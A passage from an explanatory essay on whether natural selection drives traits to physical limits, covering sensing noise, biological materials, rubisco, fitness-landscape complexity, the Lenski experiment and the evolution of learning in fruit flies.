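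More precise sensing might also use too much energy. And researchers have long selected laboratory strains for their ability to migrate in groups, which create steep gradients where precision matters less. Finding a mutant much closer to the limit would show that the cell's components allow better performance, and that energy demands or competing tasks keep the bacterium from reaching it.

### Bone, silk and muscle

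Limits set by materials are harder to define because nobody knows the best possible material for most tasks. The strength of chemical bonds gives a very loose upper limit. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, withstands about 130 gigapascals before it breaks, roughly a hundred times as much as spider silk. Engineered fibres are also far below this limit, so comparing natural materials with them shows only that better materials are possible.

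The table lists each material's strength and the energy needed to break it, which is a measure of toughness, both divided by the material's typical density. John Gosline and colleagues compiled the strengths and energies in 1999.

| Material | Strength (GPa) | Strength relative to steel, per kilogram | Energy to break it (kilojoules per kilogram) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone | 0.16 | 0.4 | 2 |
| High-tensile steel | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
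| Spider dragline silk | 1.1 | 4 | 120 |
| Carbon fibre | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Kevlar | 3.6 | 13 | 35 |

Biological materials compare much better with engineered ones per kilogram than per unit of volume. Steel is about nine times as strong as bone, but less than three times as strong for the same weight. Silk is weaker than Kevlar but takes more than three times as much energy per kilogram to break, because it stretches much further. A wooden beam can weigh about a third as much as an equally stiff steel beam of the same length. Living bone and wood can also grow and, to some extent, repair themselves, which these comparisons don't measure.

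Biological materials fall short in strength even though organisms have access to the chemical elements in stronger synthetic ones. Carbon fibre consists almost entirely of carbon, the basis of all living tissue. Kevlar's molecules are chains held together by the same kind of bond that links the amino acids in silk. But the materials form under different conditions. Manufacturers bake carbon fibre at more than 1,000 °C and spin Kevlar from concentrated sulphuric acid, while spiders spin silk from a watery solution at the temperature of their surroundings.

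Organisms can still make very strong materials under mild conditions. Barber and colleagues reported in 2015 that tiny samples of limpet teeth withstood 3 to 6.5 GPa, as much as many carbon fibres. The teeth contain very thin fibres of an iron mineral, which limpets grow in seawater. Such small samples contain few flaws, so a whole bone made of the same material would probably be weaker. Even so, the teeth show that cells can make materials much stronger than most biological materials.

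Structure makes up for some of the weakness of biological materials. Mother-of-pearl is about 95 per cent chalky mineral, but its layers of tiny plates with protein between them make it far harder to break than the mineral alone. Bone also varies with its task. John Currey reported in 1979 that a whale's ear bone was about four times as stiff as deer antler, while antler took about thirty times as much energy to break. Evolution seems to have adjusted bone's composition to suit antlers that have to survive fights and ear bones that have to carry sound, and to have done so well given the limits of bone tissue.

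Muscle falls short of physical limits. Vertebrate muscle generates a stress of about 0.3 megapascals and rarely delivers more than a few hundred watts per kilogram, whereas good electric motors deliver several thousand. In 2014, Haines and colleagues made artificial muscles from coiled fishing line that lifted about a hundred times as much as human muscle of the same length and weight, and delivered 5,300 watts per kilogram.

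Muscle falls short partly because it trades force for speed. Some crabs have claw muscles that pull several times as hard as vertebrate muscle. Their contractile units are longer, so more molecular motors pull side by side, but the muscle shortens more slowly. The fishing-line muscles turned only about 1 per cent of the heat supplied to them into work. Human muscle converts roughly a fifth to a quarter of the energy it uses, so a runner with the artificial muscles would be strong but would need about twenty times as much energy.

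These examples suggest that mild growing conditions explain much of the gap in strength, and that competing tasks explain much of the gap in muscle force. Biological designs usually make good use of the available ingredients. This gives the third condition some support, but the comparison is uneven because researchers compare sensors with a limit calculated from physics, and bones and muscles with what engineers have invented so far.

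### When precision costs too much

Even where evolution could reach a noise limit, the benefit may not justify the energy required. In 1998, Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson used measurements from the blowfly's eye to estimate how much energy neurons use to carry information. Sending one bit across a single synapse, the junction between two neurons, uses about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier. A bit in a photoreceptor's electrical signal uses between one million and ten million.

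The minimum energy that thermodynamics allows for one bit is about a thirtieth of the energy from a single ATP molecule. A fly's photoreceptor uses tens or hundreds of millions of times more than this per bit, even though it is close to a different physical limit, because it counts photons almost perfectly at low light levels.

Precision becomes more expensive as a signal improves. For a simple noisy channel, the information in each reading is

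information = ½ × log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio) bits.

Suppose a cell raises the signal-to-noise ratio by adding identical units, such as ion channels, each of which uses the same amount of energy and adds one to the ratio.

| Energy used | Signal-to-noise ratio | Information per reading (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 |

A thousand times as much energy provides only ten times as much information. Ten weak channels carrying different information would deliver 5 bits for ten units of energy, compared with 1.7 bits from one channel using the same amount. Laughlin and colleagues concluded that an animal can save energy by spreading information over many weak pathways. Each pathway would carry much less information than a single pathway could at its best.

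This calculation does not explain the shortfall in *E. coli*. The bacterium's signals are so weak that information still rises almost in proportion to the signal-to-noise ratio, so each improvement brings nearly as much information as the last. Climbing speed rises more slowly, by about 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra information, which is still a considerable benefit. Energy could explain the shortfall only if better sensing took a great deal of it or if faster climbing had little effect on growth. Neither the energy needed nor the effect on growth is known well enough to decide.

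Animals sometimes use a lot of energy to achieve precision, as they do in their rods. Okawa and colleagues estimated in 2008 that a mammalian rod uses about 100 million ATP molecules per second in darkness, and less than a quarter as much in bright light. A rod that absorbs one photon per minute therefore uses about six billion ATP molecules per photon. Night vision must be valuable enough to justify this energy use, at least for animals active in dim light.

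Eyes can disappear where vision has no value, as in some Mexican cavefish that live in permanent darkness and have no working eyes. Moran and colleagues estimated in 2015 that vision accounts for 5 to 15 per cent of resting energy use in sighted fish of the same species, depending on body size. The physics of light is the same in a cave as at the surface, so the difference lies in how useful it is to the fish to detect light.

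### A tendency with exceptions

Traits can come close to physical limits that are not set by noise. Insect lenses come close to a limit set by diffraction, and the enzyme triosephosphate isomerase comes close to one set by the rate at which molecules reach it. Traits can also fall far short of a limit that is set by noise. *E. coli* senses chemicals far less precisely than random molecule arrivals allow, although its ability to find food clearly affects its growth in some environments.

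Traits limited by noise may still tend to come closer to their limits than traits limited by materials. Rods and H1 are within a factor of ten or less of their noise limits, depending on which losses count, while many biological materials are a hundred times or more below the strength of the best chemical bonds. But researchers did not choose these cases at random. Before the new measurements, *E. coli* would have counted as another sensor near its noise limit, based on an argument made without measuring the noise inside the cell. Other sensors may also be considered nearly perfect because of indirect arguments.

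Traits should approach a noise limit when each event produces a response well above the internal noise and the extra precision is worth the energy it takes. This narrower version of the condition fits the evidence better. A photon of visible light carries almost a hundred times the typical thermal energy of a molecule, which makes it easier for a rod cell to produce a large and distinct response. A food molecule that briefly binds to a bacterium provides far less energy.

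Evidence from the male silkmoth suggests that amplification matters more than the type of signal. Karl-Ernst Kaissling and Ernst Priesner concluded in 1970 that one molecule of the female's scent can trigger a nerve impulse in the male's antenna, and that a few hundred impulses within about a second are enough to make him respond. Like *E. coli*, the moth detects molecules that arrive at random, but it can turn a single one into an electrical impulse. Because its chances of mating depend directly on this ability, the effect of a noise limit is hard to separate from that of strong selection.

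## Whether small inherited steps lead to the limit

The silkmoth's antenna evolved through a long series of ancestors, each of which had to survive and reproduce with the antenna it had. The fourth condition for selection to bring a trait to its limit is that small inherited steps lead there, without a long stretch of harmful ones.

### Peaks and valleys

Biologists describe the possible routes as paths through a fitness landscape, an idea Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, defines such a landscape as a set of genotypes, each with a fitness, in which two genotypes are neighbours if they differ at a single place in the genome. A genotype is a local peak if no neighbour is fitter. A higher peak may exist elsewhere, and the less fit genotypes between the two form a valley.

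The smallest valley involves two mutations, each of which is harmful alone.

| Genotype | Fitness |
|---|---|
| Neither mutation | 1.00 |
| Mutation A only | 0.98 |
| Mutation B only | 0.98 |
| Both mutations | 1.05 |

A population can get stuck on a local fitness peak when two parts of a protein have to fit together. A change to either part alone spoils the fit, but matching changes to both improve it. Selection removes mutants with only one of the changes, so the population doesn't reach the genotype with both, even though that genotype is 5 per cent fitter.

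A large population can still cross the valley if the second mutation arises in a carrier of the first. Suppose each mutation arises in one cell in five billion per generation, in a population of 100 million bacteria. A mutation that was beneficial by itself would appear about every 50 generations. The 2 per cent disadvantage keeps each harmful single mutant to about one cell on average, so a double mutant appears about once in 2.5 billion generations. Wider valleys take far longer to cross. Very shallow valleys are less of an obstacle, because drift can carry a population across if the loss of fitness is below about 1/(2Ne).

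### An eye in 1,829 steps

Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger worked out a route to a camera-like eye, with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (1994). Performance never falls along this route, although such an eye seems to need all its parts at once. They measured performance by the finest detail that the eye could resolve.

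The route starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a dark one. The patch sinks into a pit, whose walls shade each cell from some directions, so the cells begin to detect the direction of light. Once the pit is deep, narrowing its opening sharpens the image more than deepening it further, as in a pinhole camera. A very narrow opening lets in too little light, but by then a lens can sharpen the image instead. The lens begins as a slightly higher concentration of protein in the transparent material near the opening, which bends light a little, and it strengthens until it focuses a sharp image on the receptors.

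Nilsson and Pelger divided this route into 1,829 steps, each of which changed one length, width or protein concentration by 1 per cent. Together the steps multiply to a factor of 1.01^1,829, or about 80 million.

To convert steps into generations, they assumed that half of the variation in each measurement was inherited and that its standard deviation was 1 per cent of the average. They also assumed that selection made the average parent differ from the population by a hundredth of a standard deviation. The change per generation is then

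0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005,

or 0.005 per cent. At this rate an 80-million-fold change takes ln(80 million)/0.00005, which is just under 364,000 generations. For a small animal that breeds once a year, this is less than half a million years. The estimate is pessimistic in that only one part of the eye changes at a time.

The assumption about selection is stronger than it looks. It implies that an animal one standard deviation above the average, whose measurement is only 1 per cent better, has about 1 per cent more offspring, so the fitness elasticity is about one. If the elasticity were 0.001, the same route would take 364 million generations, and drift would overwhelm selection on 1 per cent steps in any population with an effective size (Ne) below about 50,000.

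The work was a calculation along a route that Nilsson and Pelger had chosen, although popular accounts often describe it as a computer simulation of evolution. It shows that a gradual route exists but doesn't show that an evolving population would find it. They took the light-sensitive cells as given and left out the nerves that process the image, the muscles that move the eye and the genes that shape it. They also assumed that new mutations always replenish the inherited variation.

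Gradual evolution can also end at a design much worse than another. An insect's compound eye is close to the limit for its type, but that type sees fine detail poorly. The smallest blur of a compound eye is √(2λ/R), so it would need a radius of about 12 metres to resolve a sixtieth of a degree, as people can. The jumping spider *Portia*, whose main eyes have one large lens each, resolves about 0.04 degrees, roughly six times finer than the best dragonflies.

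An insect with an eye partway between a compound eye and a single-lens eye might see worse than with either, which would explain why compound eyes persist. But nobody has shown that every route between the two designs includes a stage with worse vision. Some parasitic insects called Strepsiptera have eyes with a few dozen unusually large lenses, each of which seems to form its own small image, so at least some intermediate designs work.

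### Rubisco

Nearly all life depends on rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in photosynthesis, so selection on it should be strong, yet it performs poorly. *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* (Bouvier, Emms and colleagues, 2021) reports that in plants with C3 photosynthesis, one active site completes an average of 3.2 reactions per second. Other central enzymes typically complete 20 to 80.

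Rubisco also reacts with oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, which causes the photorespiration that nearly halves the efficiency of C3 plants. Its specificity in these plants is about 90, meaning it would react with carbon dioxide 90 times as often as with oxygen if both were equally concentrated. But dissolved oxygen is roughly 30 times as concentrated as carbon dioxide inside a leaf, so rubisco reacts with carbon dioxide only about three times as often as with oxygen.

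In 2006, Guillaume Tcherkez, Graham Farquhar and John Andrews argued that rubisco might nevertheless be almost as good as its chemistry allows. The enzyme first turns a sugar into a reactive intermediate, which can react with either carbon dioxide or oxygen. Both gases are small molecules with few features an enzyme can recognise, so rubisco can favour carbon dioxide only during the reaction, by binding the compound that forms when carbon dioxide attaches. Tighter binding makes the enzyme more selective but slows the next step, in which that compound splits. In 2010, Yonatan Savir and colleagues supported this argument by showing that four properties of rubisco in different species lay close to a single line, as if improving one always made another worse.

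Bouvier and colleagues objected that such comparisons treat related species as independent, the same problem that affected the finches' triangle. They analysed 137 flowering plants and corrected for how the plants are related. The strongest remaining trade-off, between speed and affinity for carbon dioxide, accounted for about 21 to 37 per cent of the variation, and most of the others for less than 9 per cent. They concluded that ancestry had limited rubisco more than all the trade-offs combined, probably because the enzyme evolves slowly. In 2024, Bouvier, Emms and Kelly estimated that rubisco's main protein has changed by only about one amino acid every seven million years during the history of flowering plants.

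Tcherkez and Farquhar replied in 2021 that growing conditions explain the differences between species better than ancestry does. The two effects are hard to separate because related plants often live in similar conditions. Relatives could also have similar enzymes either because they lacked useful mutations or because their enzymes were already good enough. And flowering plants are a narrow sample, so trade-offs could be weak among them even if rubisco in general has a strict limit.

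De Pins, Malbranke and colleagues (2025) found stronger signs of a limit in a wider survey, *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life*. They grouped about 68,000 known sequences and measured 221 representatives, most of them from bacteria and other microbes. Most completed fewer than 10 reactions per second at 30 °C, and no natural version clearly exceeded 30 per second. The fastest came mainly from organisms that live with little oxygen or concentrate carbon dioxide around the enzyme. These organisms can manage with a rubisco that is worse at distinguishing carbon dioxide from oxygen, so the pattern fits a trade-off between speed and affinity.

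C4 plants, which also concentrate carbon dioxide, show a milder version of this pattern. Their rubisco averages 4.2 reactions per second but has a specificity of only about 79. C4 photosynthesis evolved many times, so the enzyme's balance between speed and specificity can evidently shift when conditions change.

*Overcoming adversity through diversity* (2017) reports that the usual trade-off between affinity and speed appears to break down in diatoms, a group of algae. *Photorespiratory Engineering from an Evolutionary Perspective* (2026) describes the relationships among rubisco's properties as more complex than a simple exchange of speed for specificity.

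Experiments on mutants test more directly whether small steps can improve the enzyme. In 2025, Noam Prywes and colleagues published measurements of the effects of more than 99 per cent of the possible single amino acid changes in a bacterial rubisco. They engineered *E. coli* to depend on the enzyme and compared how bacteria carrying each mutant version grew at different carbon dioxide concentrations. A few single changes improved the enzyme's affinity for carbon dioxide, and many positions that rarely vary in nature tolerated mutation.

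Julie McDonald, Robert Wilson and Matthew Shoulders took a fast rubisco from a bacterium that lives with little oxygen and selected repeatedly for mutants that worked better in air. Their best variants, also published in 2025, were up to 25 per cent more efficient in the presence of oxygen. These gains are modest, and they came from adapting an enzyme to conditions it had not evolved in. De Pins and colleagues say that directed evolution, in which researchers select for better mutants in the laboratory, has had limited success overall.

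The effect of a mutation also depends on the rest of the enzyme, so a change that improves one rubisco can make another worse. In one group of rubiscos, de Pins and colleagues found that having the amino acid tyrosine at a certain position was associated with high speed. Adding it to other members of the group had little effect or a slightly positive one in some cases, but slowed one enzyme down.

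Rubisco's history may have left it in a poor position on the fitness landscape. The enzyme arose about 3.5 billion years ago, when the air contained more than 10 per cent carbon dioxide and almost no oxygen. Even long afterwards, according to *Biochemical characterization of predicted Precambrian RuBisCO* (2016), the atmosphere created no selective pressure for better discrimination between the two gases. By the time oxygen became a serious problem, whole metabolisms depended on rubisco, and any fundamentally different way of capturing carbon dioxide would have had to compete with it.

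The evidence favours a real chemical trade-off combined with slow evolution. But it doesn't show how far rubisco is from the best possible enzyme for capturing carbon dioxide, because the survey covers only natural forms of rubisco and the mutant experiments tested only close variants of them.

### When the climb takes too long

A population can take impossibly long to reach a peak even when the landscape has only one peak and no valleys to cross, as Kaznatcheev (2019) showed in *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution*.

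In one of his examples, each gene has two versions, and the population always moves to its fittest neighbour. Every starting point has a short route to the peak that changes each gene at most once, but moving to the fittest neighbour takes the population along a much longer one. The population first climbs as far as it can by changing one group of genes. It then changes two further genes, which alters the best combination for the first group, so it must work through that group again. Each additional pair of genes therefore doubles the number of steps in the climb and adds two more.

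| Genes | Longest direct route (steps) | Route taken (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 14 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,046 |
| 120 | 120 | about 2.3 billion billion |

At one step per second, the climb with 120 genes would take longer than the age of the universe. Kaznatcheev proved in a 2013 paper that in some landscapes with valleys, every uphill route from certain starting points is exponentially long, so no rule for choosing among beneficial mutations would help. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no process can quickly find even a local peak on every landscape with valleys.

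Landscapes can be hard even when interactions between genes are sparse. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) constructs hard landscapes in which the genes can be arranged almost in a line, with each interacting only with others nearby. By contrast, *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) identifies a large class of landscapes on which any uphill climb reaches the single peak quickly. The simplest of these are smooth landscapes, where a beneficial mutation is beneficial whatever the other genes are.

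These worst-case results prove that hard landscapes can exist, but not that organisms often face them. Kaznatcheev suggests candidates, from single genes to animals that learn. Experiments are needed to determine whether they are hard.

### A rugged landscape that is easy to climb

The largest experiments so far are more encouraging. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) varied nine DNA letters in an *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. These letters encode three neighbouring amino acids, and the team made almost all of the 4⁹ = 262,144 possible versions. They then grew the bacteria together in a low dose of the antibiotic and sequenced the gene before and after to see which versions became more common.

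The landscape had 514 peaks, about as many as a completely random landscape of the same kind would have. Only 74 were high, and 408 were less fit than the normal gene. In about one in eight pairs of mutations, each mutation was harmful alone but the two were beneficial together, as in the two-mutation example above. A population might therefore seem likely to get stuck on a low peak.

Most simulated populations reached a high peak. Papkou and colleagues ran a million simulations from random starting points, with each beneficial mutation spreading according to Kimura's formula. In these, 76.5 per cent of populations did so, after an average of 5.6 steps. In more realistic simulations, where several mutations competed at once, 73.1 per cent reached a high peak, most of them in fewer than 10,000 generations.

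High peaks were easy to reach because uphill routes led to the typical high peak from 69 per cent of all variants, compared with 0.02 per cent for the typical low peak. Much of this difference comes from the amino acid at the middle position, where nearly all working versions of the enzyme had one of two similar amino acids. Most starting points were broken enzymes, and 78 per cent of the successful climbs began by acquiring one of those two, a large step that in effect repaired the enzyme before smaller steps refined it.

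This is consistent with Kaznatcheev's result, which concerns how the length of a climb grows with the number of interacting genes. With only nine DNA letters, every version is at most nine changes from every other, so the experiment could not have revealed a climb of billions of steps. But the experiment is evidence against the older assumption that a landscape with many peaks must trap most populations far below the highest one.

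The experiment also used strong selection, and its measurements could not reliably detect fitness differences below 5 per cent. The last steps to a physical limit may bring much smaller gains than that. A high peak in this landscape is a version that grows well in the antibiotic, which is not necessarily the best enzyme physically possible.

### Broad peaks

A peak is easier to stay close to if it is broad. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, argue that performance usually depends strongly on a few combinations of parts and only weakly on many others. They are replying to critics of optimisation, who often point out that parts vary a great deal between individuals, which seems impossible if each part has to be exactly right.

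One of their examples is the arrangement of light receptors in the eye, where a random layout captures almost as much information as a perfect lattice. They modelled 1,141 receptors, each with two coordinates, so development could in principle have to control 2,282 numbers. Shifting neighbouring receptors in opposite directions has a noticeable effect on the information captured, but shifting them together, in long waves across the retina, has hardly any. This helps explain how people can each have a different, disorderly pattern of receptors without seeing much worse.

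Insect eyes are an exception, because changing the spacing of their lenses also changes the width of each lens. A disorderly array would contain many lenses far from the best width. Insect eyes are very regular, as expected if selection controls an arrangement only where it affects performance.

Suppose that moving an independent combination of parameters a distance x from its best value lowers performance by ½λx², where λ is that combination's sensitivity. In a 20-parameter model of a small nerve circuit in crabs, the sensitivities ranged over a factor of about 10 billion. Because the loss grows with the square of the distance, some combinations could vary about √(10 billion), or 100,000, times as much as others for the same loss.

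Bauer and colleagues calculated the average performance of a population whose parameters vary as widely as possible for a given average loss. If F is performance, the result is

average F = maximum F − (K × Λ/(4πe)) × e^(2S/K).

K is the number of parameters, S measures how widely they vary, e is about 2.718, and Λ is the geometric mean of the sensitivities. Suppose the first sensitivity is 1 and each one after it is half the previous one. With 21 parameters, Λ is about a thousandth, so the average loss is about a thousand times smaller than if all the sensitivities were 1 and the parameters varied as widely. With 41 parameters, the loss is about a million times smaller. A population can therefore vary widely and still perform very close to the optimum.

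This effect evidently depends on the structure of the task, not just on the number of parameters. An artificial neural network that learns to classify ordinary images has sensitivities spread over a huge range, but Bialek notes that the pattern disappears when the network learns images with randomly assigned labels.

The formula explains variation better than it explains high performance. If performance means the logarithm of fitness, the formula has the same form as Lynch's balance between selection and drift. Each parameter then lowers average log fitness by 1/(4Ne), however sensitive performance is to that parameter, just as each trait did in the estimate for complex organisms. Weakly constrained parameters vary more widely, but this doesn't bring average fitness closer to its maximum. Variation between individuals is therefore poor evidence against optimisation and no evidence for it.

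The formula also applies only near a peak. A population can easily stay on a broad peak and is more likely to reach one, but if it starts far away it may have no slope to follow. Bialek acknowledges that nobody really knows what the whole landscape looks like for real organisms.

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, found that the time needed to find a new function can grow exponentially with the length of the DNA sequence involved, even when selection can guide a broad range of sequences toward the target. Suppose, for example, that selection can guide any sequence that already matches the target in at least half of its positions. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence matches in about a quarter of its positions. The chance that it matches in at least half is about one in 15 million for a sequence of 100 letters, and about one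 in 10⁶⁴ for one of 1,000.

Evolution rarely has to start from a random sequence. Chatterjee and colleagues showed that the search becomes much faster if the genome keeps producing copies of a starting sequence that is already fairly close to the target, as it might by duplicating an existing gene. If one copy drifts away from the target, another can start again from nearby. New functions should therefore be easiest to evolve when they resemble existing ones.

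### How fast selection can work

Even where a route exists, selection needs time to follow it. We can measure its progress in bits of information. If selection determines which of the four letters occupies one position in the genome, it adds two bits.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved an upper limit on this progress:

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C.

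N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction. C measures how much fitness varies between individuals. It cannot be very large, because each species has a limit on how many offspring one individual can produce.

For a sexual population of 10,000 with a modest C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, or 600 million bits over a million generations. That is a tenth of what the human genome could hold. Earlier theories would have allowed only about 0.03 bits per generation, or 30,000 in total. They assumed strong selection, which quickly determines a few positions. Weak selection can slightly shift the odds at a huge number of positions at once, which adds up to more information for the same variation in fitness.

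Hledík and colleagues doubt that human ancestors gained information this fast. Some of the selection was probably strong, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. The limit is also so high that it would seldom constrain a single trait, whose design might depend on a few thousand DNA letters. It is more likely to matter when a great many traits have to improve together.

A moving optimum is a more ordinary obstacle. Suppose that selection on a trait strengthens in proportion to its distance from the optimum, so that β = γ × distance. By Lande's equation, the trait changes by G × γ × distance per generation. If the optimum moves at a steady speed v, the trait falls behind until it changes just as fast, which happens at

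distance = v/(G × γ).

With a genetic variance (G) of 0.5, a γ of 0.02 and an optimum that moves 0.01 standard deviations per generation, the trait lags one standard deviation behind the optimum. A trait with a tenth of the genetic variance would lag ten standard deviations behind, unless the population died out first.

Rubisco may be trailing in this way. Carbon dioxide levels fell substantially around 30 million years ago, which made the enzyme's tendency to react with oxygen instead of carbon dioxide more harmful. At a rate of one amino acid change every seven million years, its main protein would have changed in only about four places since then.

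### Fitness that keeps rising

Biologists can keep the optimum constant in the laboratory. In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor and fed them the same small amount of glucose every day. Each day, researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations so that they can revive ancestors and make them compete directly with their descendants. The experiment has now run for more than 80,000 generations.

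After 10,000 generations, fitness seemed to be approaching a plateau. It was not. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported in 2013 that fitness had continued to rise for 50,000 generations, and that a curve without an upper limit fitted better than one that levelled off. In this curve, fitness relative to the ancestor after t generations is

fitness = (1 + bt)^a,

with a close to 0.1 and b close to 0.005. By this formula, fitness is about 1.4 after 5,000 generations, 1.7 after 50,000 and 2.2 after 500,000. Each tenfold increase in time adds only about a quarter, but the improvement never stops. A curve of this type fitted to the first 20,000 generations also predicted the later measurements well, whereas the levelling curve underestimated them.

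Fitness cannot rise forever, because physics limits how fast a cell can grow and divide. The curve implies only that the bacteria were still short of that limit after decades of strong, consistent selection in a constant environment. Wild populations, whose surroundings change, are even less likely to reach the peak of any particular fitness landscape. By 50,000 generations, however, the bacteria were improving so slowly that a biologist measuring growth over a few hundred generations could easily have thought they were at their optimum.

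Kaznatcheev argues that hard landscapes would produce this slow, unending climb. Wiser and colleagues derived the same curve from a simpler model, in which each beneficial mutation reduces the benefit of the next and beneficial mutations compete within the population. Since both explanations predict similar curves, the rise in fitness cannot show that the bacteria face a hard landscape.

One of the 12 populations also made a much larger leap. After about 31,500 generations, it evolved the ability to feed on the citrate in its medium, which *E. coli* normally cannot do when oxygen is present, and it grew several times as dense. In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported restarting evolution from frozen samples of this population. The ability evolved again only when they started from generation 20,000 or later, so earlier mutations must have made it more likely. Later work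 suggests that at least one of these mutations had spread because it helped the cells use acetate, a waste product of their growth on glucose.

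## Has selection acted strongly and directly on general learning ability?

The citrate-eating bacteria took more than 31,000 generations to start using a new food, whereas an animal can learn to use one within its lifetime. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* gives the example of birds that quickly learn to press a lever for food, although levers do not occur in nature. Learning here means a change in behaviour that comes from remembered experience, and general learning ability is the ability to learn many different tasks, including new ones.

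An animal can be very good at one learned skill without having much general learning ability. Clark's nutcrackers, birds that hide food for the winter, can remember several thousand hiding places, but that does not show that they learn other things quickly. Animals are also born prepared to learn some things more easily than others. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling found that rats learned to avoid a sweet taste when it came before sickness but not when it came before an electric shock. *Origins of Knowledge* describes how rats link sights and sounds more easily with shocks than with sickness.

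A larger brain does not necessarily make an animal a better learner, because brains also control movement, process sensations and regulate the body. Researchers still often use brain size as a stand-in for learning ability because fossil skulls preserve it and nobody can test how an extinct animal learned.

### When learning pays

Learning is of little use in an environment that never changes, because selection can build in the right behaviour from birth, or in one that changes so fast that experience is soon out of date. According to *Nematode mind*, selection favours learning between these extremes, where the environment varies within a generation but remains fairly predictable.

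A simple model shows both limits. Suppose an animal chooses between two foods 100 times in its life, and only one of them is good at any time. An animal with a fixed preference is right whenever its preferred food is the good one. A learner chooses at random for its first 10 choices and gets half of them right. It then chooses correctly until the other food becomes the good one, when it has to start again. If the good food changes every m choices, the fraction of the learner's choices that are right is 1 − 10/(2m). Suppose also that the brain tissue for learning uses up the benefit of 5 correct choices in every 100.

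| World | Best fixed preference | Learner, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| The same food is good in 95% of places | 95% | 90% |
| Each food is good in half of all places | 50% | 90% |
| The foods swap every 10 choices | 50% | 45% |

The learner does best only in the middle row. Changes between generations favour learning even more than differences between places do, because a family with the wrong fixed preference may die out in a bad generation.

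The same model shows how strongly selection acts on learning speed. If a learner needs k trial choices, its share of correct choices is 1 − k/(2m). Learning 1 per cent faster reduces k by 1 per cent. Leaving out the cost of brain tissue, and supposing that fitness is proportional to correct choices, the fitness elasticity of learning speed is

(k/2m) / (1 − k/2m).

With 100 choices between swaps, the elasticity is 0.053 for an animal that needs 10 trials to learn and 0.005 for one that needs a single trial, so returns diminish, as they did for the saturating enzyme. In a population with an effective size (Ne) of ten thousand, selection could favour 1 per cent improvements until the animal needed only about one trial. But if only a tenth of fitness depended on these choices, improvement would stall while the animal still needed nine or ten.

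Faster learning matters more when there is less time to use what has been learned. With 20 choices between swaps, the elasticity for an animal that needs 10 trials rises to 0.33. *Need for speed* (Liedtke and Fromhage, 2019) reached a similar conclusion with a simulation in which short lives favoured better learning. This conflicts with the common assumption that only long-lived animals benefit enough from a capable brain to offset the resources it requires.

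Learning has several disadvantages. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, notes that inexperienced animals make mistakes, such as young birds that die because they are poor at finding food, and that gathering and storing information takes energy. An animal also has to build and maintain the brain tissue needed for learning, whether or not it learns anything. According to Kawecki, the human brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest, and as much as 50 per cent in infants.

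### Flies that evolved to learn faster

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki tested how readily learning improves when it directly affects reproduction. Starting with 2,000 fruit flies from Basel, they set up eight selected populations and eight controls, with about 150 adults in each. Every generation, the flies could lay eggs on a jelly made from orange juice or one made from pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the jellies offered to the selected populations also contained quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid. For the next six hours, both jellies were free of quinine.

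Mery and Kawecki bred each generation of flies only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit jelly that had not contained bitter quinine. A fly therefore left more descendants if it remembered which fruit to avoid. They switched the bitter fruit every generation, so an inborn preference for either one would not help. The control flies never encountered quinine.

At first, the bitter jelly had no detectable effect on where the flies later laid their eggs. From about generation 15, the selected populations consistently favoured the right fruit. In later tests, they changed their preference after 45 minutes of training, while the controls needed 135 to 225 minutes. The selected flies still remembered three hours after training, whereas the controls showed no sign of remembering after two hours.

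With 315 minutes of training, however, the controls did as well as the selected flies. Selection had improved the flies' sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, but it had not raised the level they could eventually reach.

Mery and Kawecki estimated that by generation 23, better learning gave the selected flies a 15 per cent fitness advantage under the experimental conditions. In a population of 150, drift overwhelms selection only when the advantage is below about 0.3 per cent. Selection was this strong because each correct choice of jelly directly increased a fly's number of offspring.

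The flies also became better at tasks other than the one they evolved on. They learned to choose between apple and tomato, which they had never encountered. Kawecki reports that they did better in a very different test, avoiding a smell that had come before violent shaking, and that they remembered it better a day later. All these tests involved avoiding something unpleasant, although Mery mentions unpublished results suggesting that the flies also learned better from sugar rewards.

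### What better learning cost

The selected flies had become worse at surviving as larvae when food was short. Mery and Kawecki put 10 eggs from a selected or control population in each vial, along with 10 eggs from a white-eyed strain and too little food for all of them. Control flies made up about 80 per cent of the survivors in their vials, while selected flies made up only about 55 per cent in theirs. That is about four control flies per white-eyed survivor, compared with about 1.2 selected flies.

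Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning ability and longevity* that the selected flies also had lifespans 15 per cent shorter than those of controls. Conversely, flies from populations selected for long life learned almost 40 per cent less well when young. Kawecki thinks the loss of lifespan matters little in nature, where flies rarely live long enough to age. The weakness of the larvae is more serious, because wild larvae often compete for small patches of food.

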